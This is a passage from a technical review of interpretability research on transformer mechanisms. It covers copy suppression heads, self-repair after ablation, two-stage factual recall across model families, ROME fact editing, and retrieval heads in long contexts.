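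Another theory is that these heads form because they reduce overconfidence. A model trains by minimising −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising a correct prediction from 98% to 99% reduces this loss by only 0.01. If the prediction is wrong, the same change halves the probability left for all the other tokens, which can add 0.69 to the loss. Heads that restrain very confident predictions would therefore be useful in every family, whatever its embeddings. In GPT-2 small, most heads make the predictions more confident, while L10H7 makes them less confident and stands out from all the others. But this could be a side effect of suppressing copies, and the reason a head forms may differ from its main use in the finished model.

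The remaining theory is that negative heads correct naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared, so early heads may learn to copy indiscriminately, and other heads then learn to suppress the mistakes. This theory also predicts negative heads in every family, but adds that they should form together with copying or after it.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides the best evidence on timing. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the repeated name in IOI prompts, so they do worse than chance. In Pythia-160M, accuracy falls to 32% after 2,000 steps, although the model's loss on ordinary text keeps improving. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that promoted the repeated name at this low point. When they changed the name these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, which confirms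 that the heads copy.

They then took the head that most helped to suppress the repeated name in the finished model and traced it back through training. For the last column of the table, they put this head's final weights into the model at its low point.

| Model | Attention to second mention: low point / end | Direct effect on repeated name's score: low point / end | Share of later improvement gained from the final weights |
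|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.01 / 0.93 | −0.03 / −6.22 | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.06 / 0.34 | −0.01 / −2.10 | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.01 / 0.53 | −0.03 / −7.27 | 41% |

Copying came first in these models, as the naive copying theory predicts. However, Dahiya and Blondin chose the suppressing head at the end of training, so a different head could have done some suppressing earlier. They also don't claim to know why copying develops first. The results fit the overconfidence theory less well. At the low point, Pythia-160M gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, and the suppressing head became active within the next 1,000 steps. The head can't have been lowering near-certain predictions on these prompts, though it may have done so on other text.

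The order was the same in two of Stanford's GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, replacing the output of the head that later became a suppressing head had almost no effect, but at the end of training it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. In OLMo-1B, Dahiya and Blondin tested only the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name. Replacing it helped very slightly early in training and did great damage at the end, which fits the same order but does not identify a suppressing head.

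L10H7's failures don't help to choose between the theories. Many of the tokens it fails to suppress are function words such as "of" and "the". These have small output vectors in GPT-2, so they are less prone to overconfident prediction and to the effect of tied embeddings, and the appearance of one is weak evidence that it will appear again. Llama and Qwen would be a better test of the tied-embedding theory, because both families include small models with tied embeddings and larger ones without. A researcher would still have to separate the effect of tying from that of size.

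## Self-repair and backup heads

Ablating the heads whose prediction triggers a copy suppression head also stops the suppression, so the predicted word's score falls by less than the ablated heads had contributed. This is one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a model offset the loss of an earlier one. Ablation is the usual test of whether a component matters, so self-repair can lead researchers to miss a mechanism that a new model contains.

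### Definition and a worked example

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair for a single attention head as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's score after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda replace its output with its output on unrelated text, which usually adds almost nothing to the correct token's score, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing else in the model changed, the score would fall by 0.5 as well. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

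If a head affects the output only through other heads, the formula can't show whether anything compensated for its loss, because the head has almost no direct effect.

### Four routes to the same result

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads began to copy the correct name. According to *Copy Suppression*, the name movers' output normally makes these backup heads attend less to that name. Without that output, they attend to the name more and raise its score. Removing the part of the name movers' output that points along the name's output vector left most backup heads almost unaffected, so the signal they respond to is not simply the predicted name, and nobody knows what the rest of it represents.

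**Suppression heads lose their target.** With the name movers gone, the negative heads subtract less from the score of "Mary".

**Normalization rescales what remains.** Before the output matrix, the model divides the final residual vector r by a factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. If u is the correct token's output vector, its score is r·u/S. Now suppose a researcher ablates a head with nothing after it except this normalisation. The vector changes by Δ and the factor becomes S′. With ΔDE = Δ·u/S, the new score is

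(r + Δ)·u/S′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE),

and subtracting the old score gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

If the vector gets shorter, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term raises a positive score. For a score of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a ΔDE of −0.5, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The self-repair is 0.19, even though no other component has changed its output.

The vector usually gets shorter, probably because a head that raises the right token's score tends to write in the same direction as other components. Rushing and Nanda examined a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another head in the same layer, replacing the output with zero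 sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head's output had also been raising it.

**MLP neurons stop erasing.** Some late neurons subtract part of what earlier components have added. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the score falls by only 0.3. In the first-generation Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head and identified the neuron that compensated most on each token. In over 40% of cases, that neuron, one of 11,008 in the layer, compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The compensating neurons vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

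### GPT-2, Chinchilla, Pythia and the first Llama

Self-repair is very strong in the original case, GPT-2 small. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated the model's three main name movers, its preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, and the combined direct effect of the eight known backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. *Copy Suppression* measured each later attention head's contribution to the repair and attributed 39% of it to the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10.

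The same study found that ablating the name movers in one of Stanford's GPT-2 small models also made a later head subtract less from the right name's score. But without ablation, this head attended equally to the right name and to the second mention of the subject, whereas the negative heads in the original GPT-2 small attend more to the right name. So the compensation recurred in a second model of the same design, but the head responsible behaved differently. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair for head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, increased with fine-tuning on IOI. The paper hypothesizes that fine-tuning adds backup heads.

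*The Hydra Effect* found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by ablating one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In the paper's examples, removing an attention layer made a later attention layer, layer 20, contribute more to the answer and made late MLPs suppress the answer less. Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout during training causes backup behaviour, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout. Since the study ablated and measured whole layers, it does not show that Chinchilla has individual backup heads like GPT-2's.

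Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text in several sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Many late heads in every family showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they had the largest direct effects. The repair was usually partial and very noisy. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the change in score after ablation had no clear relation to the direct effect on the same token, and on some tokens ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

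Rushing and Nanda's best-known figure, that normalization accounts for about 30%, is a share of the head's direct effect, though it is easily misread as a share of all self-repair. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect, then cut off values below 0% and above 100% before averaging. The figure depends heavily on these cut-offs, and Rushing and Nanda treat it as a rough indication that normalization matters for self-repair.

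### Tests in newer families

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separated these routes on IOI prompts. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name caused 0.97 logits of repair. Suppression heads supplied 0.32 of this, all other heads and MLPs together 0.51, and normalization 0.14. The suppression heads' share is about a third, not far from the 39% in GPT-2 small, although the two studies counted different components.

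Researchers removed a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits in six Pythia models and measured how far the preference for the right name dropped. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected later heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate. A negative drop means that the preference increased.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall with nothing held | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
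|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss, while the three larger ones made up only about a third to a half of it. One reason is that suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so the larger model can recover less by reducing suppression. Gupta and colleagues also ran their decomposition on Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's OPT family, and found the same trend with size in OPT.

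The Pythia models' backup heads do not look much like GPT-2 small's. A single head accounted for 90% of the increase in attention heads' contributions in Pythia-1B, but it took 34 heads to account for that share in Pythia-12B. In Pythia-410M, the backup heads compensated when the name-retrieving heads were fully ablated, but not when those heads' output was removed only from the backup heads' input. The signal that triggers the backup heads must therefore pass through other components. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the weights suggest that backup heads read the name movers' output directly.

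Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a backup switches on. They asked Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the signal λ in these neurons from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value on the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict.

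A dormant backup should contribute nothing new until the signal drops below some threshold. Instead, 68 of the 81 directions followed a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

where own and γ are constants for each direction. In 52 of them γ was negative, so the contribution grew steadily as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions oppose the main neurons all the time and that ablation only releases the opposition.

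The straight lines are good evidence against a threshold, at least on this task. But a negative slope could come from a component that subtracts less or from one that adds more. GPT-2 small's backup name movers already add 0.57 to the right answer in normal runs, so neither "opposition" nor "dormant" describes them well. The 52 directions are also weak evidence of how common such components are, because the researchers chose all 81 directions for writing words related to truth or falsehood.

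Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the two percentages are shares of different quantities. Also, removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, but replacing a neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of compensation, which appears in most newer families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or the Phi models. The researchers compared the vectors that neighbouring layers write and found that each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tends to cancel part of what the previous one wrote. When they strengthened a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the output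 entirely, the next layer wrote partly in the direction of the removed output. They caution that this may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, since complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in training.

Gong and colleagues ran the widest test of backup heads outside GPT-2, covering eight models with six architectures, but they tested induction heads, not name movers. The heads their method selected as backups completed the induction circuit better than random sets of the same size in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads show little self-repair, so induction may be a hard case for detecting it.

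Compensation therefore recurs in every family where researchers have looked for it, at least on some task. However, the particular backup heads of GPT-2 small have not been shown to recur. No study has found heads in Llama, Qwen or Gemma that normally attend less to a name because name movers have copied it, and that start copying it when the name movers are removed. One possible explanation is that models have no dedicated backup heads. Rushing and Nanda note that GPT-2 small's backup name movers also move names on ordinary text. They suggest that the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer corrects whatever is still missing, so any later head with the right ability can compensate. They call this speculative, and specialised circuits such as the S-inhibition heads don't fit it well.

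### When a real replication looks like a failure

Ablating the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues discovered them, reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 11%. A researcher who relied on ablation alone might conclude that these heads hardly matter. The same test could also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that another model family lacks a mechanism.

This may be why accuracy rose when Xu ablated candidate name movers in Pythia 1B. Gupta and colleagues also saw an improvement in this model, but the preference fell by 0.82 when they held the backup and suppression heads at their normal outputs. Holding the backup heads alone made little difference, so suppression heads probably did most of the compensating. It is plausible that Xu's result was a false negative, but the two studies chose and ablated heads differently, so the second does not prove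 it.

Self-repair can also make two models with the same mechanism look different. Gupta and colleagues estimate that when direct contribution falls by 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M ends up slightly better than before, while Pythia-12B loses 0.38 logits. A researcher who compared a small model from one family with a large one from another could mistake this for a difference between families.

The first safeguard is to report the direct effect next to the effect of ablation. A large direct effect with a small drop in performance suggests repair, whereas two small values suggest that the head does little on these prompts. The researcher can then repeat the ablation with later heads held at their normal outputs. In GPT-2 small, holding the eight known backups this way removed a further 0.57 of the preference. But this method can overshoot. In Pythia-2.8B, the preference fell by twice the contribution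 removed when both groups were held. It is therefore best to report the results with and without holding.

To find unknown backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

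Experiments also need to control for normalization by keeping the scaling factor at its value from the normal run. This raised the 94% to 98%, because it removed changes in heads that were not backups. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, which tends to change the length of the residual vector most.

Ahmad and colleagues raise another objection to zero ablation. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Its neutral value is 2, so setting it to zero pushes it past the value for "false" instead of removing the signal. On the false statement, this strengthens the correct answer and makes the neuron look unnecessary. Setting it to 2 would remove the signal in both cases.

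For heads with no direct effect, such as those that detect the repeated name in IOI, researchers can still use joint ablation or patch the heads' normal outputs into a run on an altered prompt.

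## Recall of facts in two stages

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The answer isn't in the prompt, as it was in the binding experiments, so the model has to recall it from its weights. According to the standard account, this happens in two stages. In the early and middle layers, MLPs add facts about the Space Needle to the residual stream at the last token of its name. In later layers, attention heads at the final position ("downtown") extract the fact needed to complete the prompt.

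This account comes from two studies. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly on GPT-2 XL. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

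1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run, but puts some of the saved activations back.

The indirect effect of the restored activations is

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and restoration) − P(Seattle, with noise only).

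Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. At the last subject token, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs around layer 17 raised it by 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the final position, where restoring its outputs in ten layers around layer 32 raised the probability from 8.5% to 16.5%. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers.

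Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream at one token and layer while holding that token's MLPs to their noisy outputs, which kept the restored information from passing through them. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped. Severing attention in the same way had no comparable effect. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject while the model processes the subject's last token. There were exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the activations that mattered were at "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

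### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues tested which earlier positions the final position has to attend to, and in which layers. They blocked attention from the final position to a chosen earlier position by setting the attention score to −∞ before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They did this for nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is in downtown"), cut it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues count the arrival of the relation information as a separate step between enrichment and extraction.

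The logit lens converts the residual stream at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, which indicates what information it contains. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing ten early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

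For 68.2% of the facts, at the final position, at least one attention layer wrote a vector whose top token was the answer, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When attention did this, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation. The attention heads must therefore select the answer rather than just copy the most prominent attribute.

### Seventeen models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated much of this work on 17 models: four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, three Llama 3 models, five Qwen2.5 models and four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The distilled models are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, so they are not a separate family. The experiments used 100 facts that the model recalled correctly and focused on the last token of the subject.

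Their restoration and severing tests followed Meng and colleagues. In a third test, they zeroed the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token. They then measured the share of the model's top 50 tokens that were related to the subject, using a sentence-embedding model so that near-synonyms also counted. The table shows which early components mattered most in each test.

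| Models | Restoration | Severing | Zeroing five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-J (5) | MLPs; also attention in GPT-2 Large | MLPs | MLPs in most |
| Llama 3 (3) | MLPs | MLPs | MLPs in the 1B and 8B models, attention in the 3B model |
| Qwen2.5 (5) | attention and MLPs | MLPs | attention in most |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (3) | attention and MLPs | MLPs | attention in the 1.5B model, both in the 14B model, inconsistent in the 7B model |
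| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama (1) | MLPs | MLPs | MLPs |

The GPT models fit the original account fairly well. The Llama results are mixed, because restoring attention in the 3B model had no clear effect but zeroing early attention had a large one. Restoring early attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a notably large effect, concentrated in one layer. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts more in early attention than in MLPs.

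The distilled models mostly behaved like their base models, as expected if further training leaves the mechanism in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives similar evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, where the subject and object positions were important in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions.

### Whether Qwen stores facts in attention

The severing test does not support Choe and colleagues' conclusion. In four models, they severed the layers where the indirect effect was most concentrated and measured how much of it disappeared.

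| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test Qwen looks almost the same as Llama, and it depends on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention because information can go around a blocked layer. That may be true, but it would also apply to Llama and GPT-2, so it doesn't explain why the difference between families disappears.

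A simpler explanation is that early attention in Qwen identifies the subject and the MLPs then recall the facts. To recognise "The Space Needle", the model has to bring information from "Space" to the last token of "Needle". Restoring early attention in a noisy run would give later MLPs a clean version of the name, from which they could retrieve "Seattle". Zeroing early attention would prevent the MLPs from recognising the subject. But once the residual stream contains the whole name, severing attention should do little harm, while severing the MLPs should do a lot. This explanation fits all three results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

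The same pattern had already appeared in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues saw stronger early attention effects in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, than in GPT-2. They suggested that attention might store more of the facts in these models, or that models with fewer layers have to process the name within a layer or two. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) then severed attention in GPT-J and found that the effect of restoring the residual stream hardly changed. It attributed the early attention effects to the recognition of names made of several tokens.

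Choe and colleagues tested this idea with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Restoring early attention still had a larger effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in the GPT models. This is the best evidence for their view, because a single-token name does not have to be assembled from several tokens, but it is not decisive. An attention head can attend to its own position, so its clean output may still carry the noisy token's original identity to later MLPs. Choe and colleagues reported only the restoration test for these prompts, and a severing test would have been more informative.

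Zeroing five layers is also a coarse intervention. It removes attention or MLP outputs from about a third of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B but only a tenth in GPT-2 XL. The test counts all words related to the subject, so it measures enrichment in general, not whether the model still gives the right answer.

The restoration test has two weaknesses of its own. First, it measures probabilities. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found that in EuroLLM, a multilingual model, attention at the last subject token looked more important when measured with probabilities than with logits. Second, the test relies on random noise, which may push the model into unnatural states. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing the subject with another real one.

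Early attention is probably still important in Qwen. Venkatesh's first-layer ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B destroyed the model's recall of facts, which also fits this view. But it has not been proven that the attention weights store the facts. Choe and colleagues also could not link the difference to any single design choice. For example, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use grouped-query attention but gave different results.

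The Qwen results contradict at most one claim about the enrichment stage, that MLPs are the main source of the added facts. They agree with the original account that the early layers at the subject's last token are critical. Choe and colleagues did not test the extraction stage, because they never blocked attention from the final position to the subject, as Geva and colleagues had done.

### How early the subject is ready in Llama and Qwen

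Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. They copied the subject's representation at one layer into all later layers at the same positions. If the model still gave the right answer, it needed no further processing at those positions. On average, it needed none after 4.6 of 32 layers in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, so enrichment finishes early in both models.

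They then searched for a minimal set of layers that the subject has to pass through. These sets had gaps in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen. For more than 80% of the facts in each model, another set of layers, usually deeper, could also produce the answer. It is unclear whether the models use these alternatives when nobody intervenes. The method also treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate the role of attention from that of MLPs.

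One result complicates the division into two stages. When Hochman and colleagues put the subject's finished representation into the later layers but a different subject's into the earlier layers, Llama lost the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Conflicting information can't be the only reason, because putting the finished representation into every layer also failed in 37% of cases in Llama and 63% in Qwen. Later tokens apparently often take information from the subject's representation before it is finished.

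### Extraction in newer models

The order that Geva and colleagues found also appears in Llama-3.2-3B. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens at the final position. For 43% of English prompts, the top token at layer 16 named the relation (for example, "religion"). Correct answers began to appear around layer 15 and were most common at layer 21. These results are evidence only about timing, because the logit lens does not show which positions the answer came from.

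Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell five relations apart in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model. Probes that used what each attention head wrote just before the answer were right 90% to 91% of the time in all four models. When the probes used only what the heads took from the last token of the subject, accuracy fell to about 65%. In both families, much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other words, as the account predicts, although the probes can't show that the models use it.

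There is also some causal evidence. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B on invented biographies, some of which disagreed about a person's university or employer. In all four models, uncertainty between the two answers appeared only in the last few layers. Patching one late attention layer at the final position switched GPT-2 XL's answer in up to 23.5% of cases. Late attention can therefore influence the model's answer, but a single layer usually does not determine it.

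The closest evidence for Gemma comes from Franco and colleagues, who traced how Gemma 2 2B retrieves "Austin". This looks like extraction, but the evidence comes from a single prompt. Little of this research has studied OLMo.

Two studies found a more complicated process at the final position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several independent contributions add up to the answer. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of Jordan's attributes, including irrelevant ones such as "Chicago". Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of sports in general, including "tennis". If each group adds 2 to the words it affects, "basketball" gets 4, while "Chicago" and "tennis" get 2 each. Mixed heads, which respond to both the subject and the relation, and MLPs also contribute to the answer. On this account, no single head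 has to use the relation to look up the right attribute. Fierro and colleagues describe the evidence as coming from GPT and Pythia models.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studied three GPT-2 sizes, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B. It found that some heads carry the subject to the final position, where later MLPs convert it into the answer. For "The capital of France is", the heads would deliver "France" and the MLPs would turn it into "Paris". Other heads convert the subject into the answer themselves. If late MLPs do part of the recall, the early layers do not store all the facts.

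### Multilingual models and Mamba

XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, is the clearest exception to early MLP enrichment. Fierro and colleagues ran causal tracing on XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, a Google model that reads its input with a separate encoder. They found an important early MLP site at the last subject token in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM, even for English.

Extraction differed too. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention produced the answer in most English cases, as in GPT-2 XL, but for most other languages MLPs often produced it when no earlier attention layer had. The relation also did not always arrive before the subject. In EuroLLM, blocking the relation words did the most damage at two points, one in the early layers and one in the later layers.

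Mamba provides a test on a very different design, with no attention heads or MLPs. It passes information along the text through a running state that it updates at each token. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B. They replaced the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, and then restored activations from the original run. As in the GPT models, the activations that mattered were in the early and middle layers at the last subject token and in the late layers at the final position.

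However, no component of Mamba specialised in the early site as MLPs do in transformers. Blocking the flow of information from the subject impaired recall in the first layers, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48, where the information moves on to later tokens. The method blocked the flow to all later tokens at once, so it is less precise than attention knockout.

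Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the similarity arises because the models read from left to right. A model can first recognise the whole subject at the end of the name, so it makes sense for recall to begin there. This would explain why the location of enrichment recurs more reliably than the component responsible for it. If this hypothesis is right, Gemma and OLMo should also enrich the subject at its last token.

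### What this means for editing facts

Methods for editing a model's knowledge often assume that early or middle MLPs store the facts. The best known is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. ROME treats an MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle". To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

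W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and the C term keeps changes to other memories small. In GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of test questions.

Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLPs, but they didn't test any edits, and where a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that researchers can change a fact by editing layers other than the ones causal tracing identifies. In Mamba, ROME worked on any of three kinds of matrix, over a wide range of layers. Hochman and colleagues' explanation is that an edit succeeds if it changes any step the subject has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

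A successful ROME edit is therefore weak evidence that MLPs store facts, and early attention effects in Qwen do little to show that MLP edits will fail there. Trying edits at every layer and in both components would be more useful for a new family. Sen Sharma and colleagues did such a sweep for Mamba on 2,000 facts. They checked whether the model gave the new answer, whether it still did when the prompt was reworded, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same.

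Even those checks may be too lenient. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME. The edits worked reliably on the edited statement but much less well on reversed statements and synonyms. An edited model might output that the capital of Canada is Rome, but not that Rome is the capital of Canada. In these cases the edit has changed an association between particular words, and the model can still recall the original fact in other ways.

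Some newer methods edit a model in more than one place. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B recall rules from formulas, descriptions and worked instances, and it argues for editing several layers together. But it traced only MLPs, so it doesn't show whether attention matters more in Qwen. For facts that require several steps, *ACE* (2025) found in both GPT-J and Qwen3-8B that some neurons activate others in sequence along the chain of reasoning. Editing one link may therefore leave the rest of the chain producing the old answer.

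## Retrieval heads in long contexts

To answer a question from a long document rather than from its weights, a model has to find the relevant passage among thousands of tokens in the prompt and copy the words to the position where it generates the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed this ability to a small set of attention heads, which they named retrieval heads.

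### Finding a planted sentence

Researchers usually test this ability with the needle-in-a-haystack task, in which they insert a sentence into a long, unrelated text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. In the 2024 study, one inserted sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The researchers also checked that the model could not answer from its own knowledge.

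Suppose the model is answering by repeating the planted sentence. A head copies a token if, at the moment the model generates that token, the head's highest attention falls on the same token inside the planted sentence. If k is the set of tokens in the sentence and g_h the set that head h copies, then

retrieval score of h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|.

For example, the planted sentence might be "Eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on your first day", which has ten tokens if each word counts as one. When the model generates "sandwich", the head attends most to "sandwich" in the planted sentence, and it does the same for "Dolores", "Park" and "day". For the other six words, it attends most to the first token of the text. Its score is 4/10 = 0.4. If it copies nothing in a second test, its average score drops to 0.2. Attending to "Park" while the model generates "Dolores" doesn't count, and neither does giving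 the right word the second-highest attention.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using three planted sentences, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten insertion depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

This score does not separate retrieval heads from induction heads, which follow a simpler copying pattern. Once the model has generated "Dolores", an induction head attends to "Park" in the planted sentence, and its score rises when the model generates that word. Wu and colleagues consider the two kinds distinct because retrieval heads select information according to the context, but after the first word of the answer, both kinds can score equally.

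### Eleven models from four families

The survey covered Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen1.5 and 01.AI's Yi. It included base models, chat models, versions with longer contexts and one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7B. The other models had 6 to 34 billion parameters. In every model, about 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

A few heads were active in every test, meaning that they copied at least one token each time. There were 12 in Llama-2-7B-80K (the paper's introduction gives 13) and 36 in Yi-6B-200K. A head that copied only "Dolores" in every test would count as always active, even though its score would be just 0.1. Weaker retrieval heads were active only for certain words or contexts.

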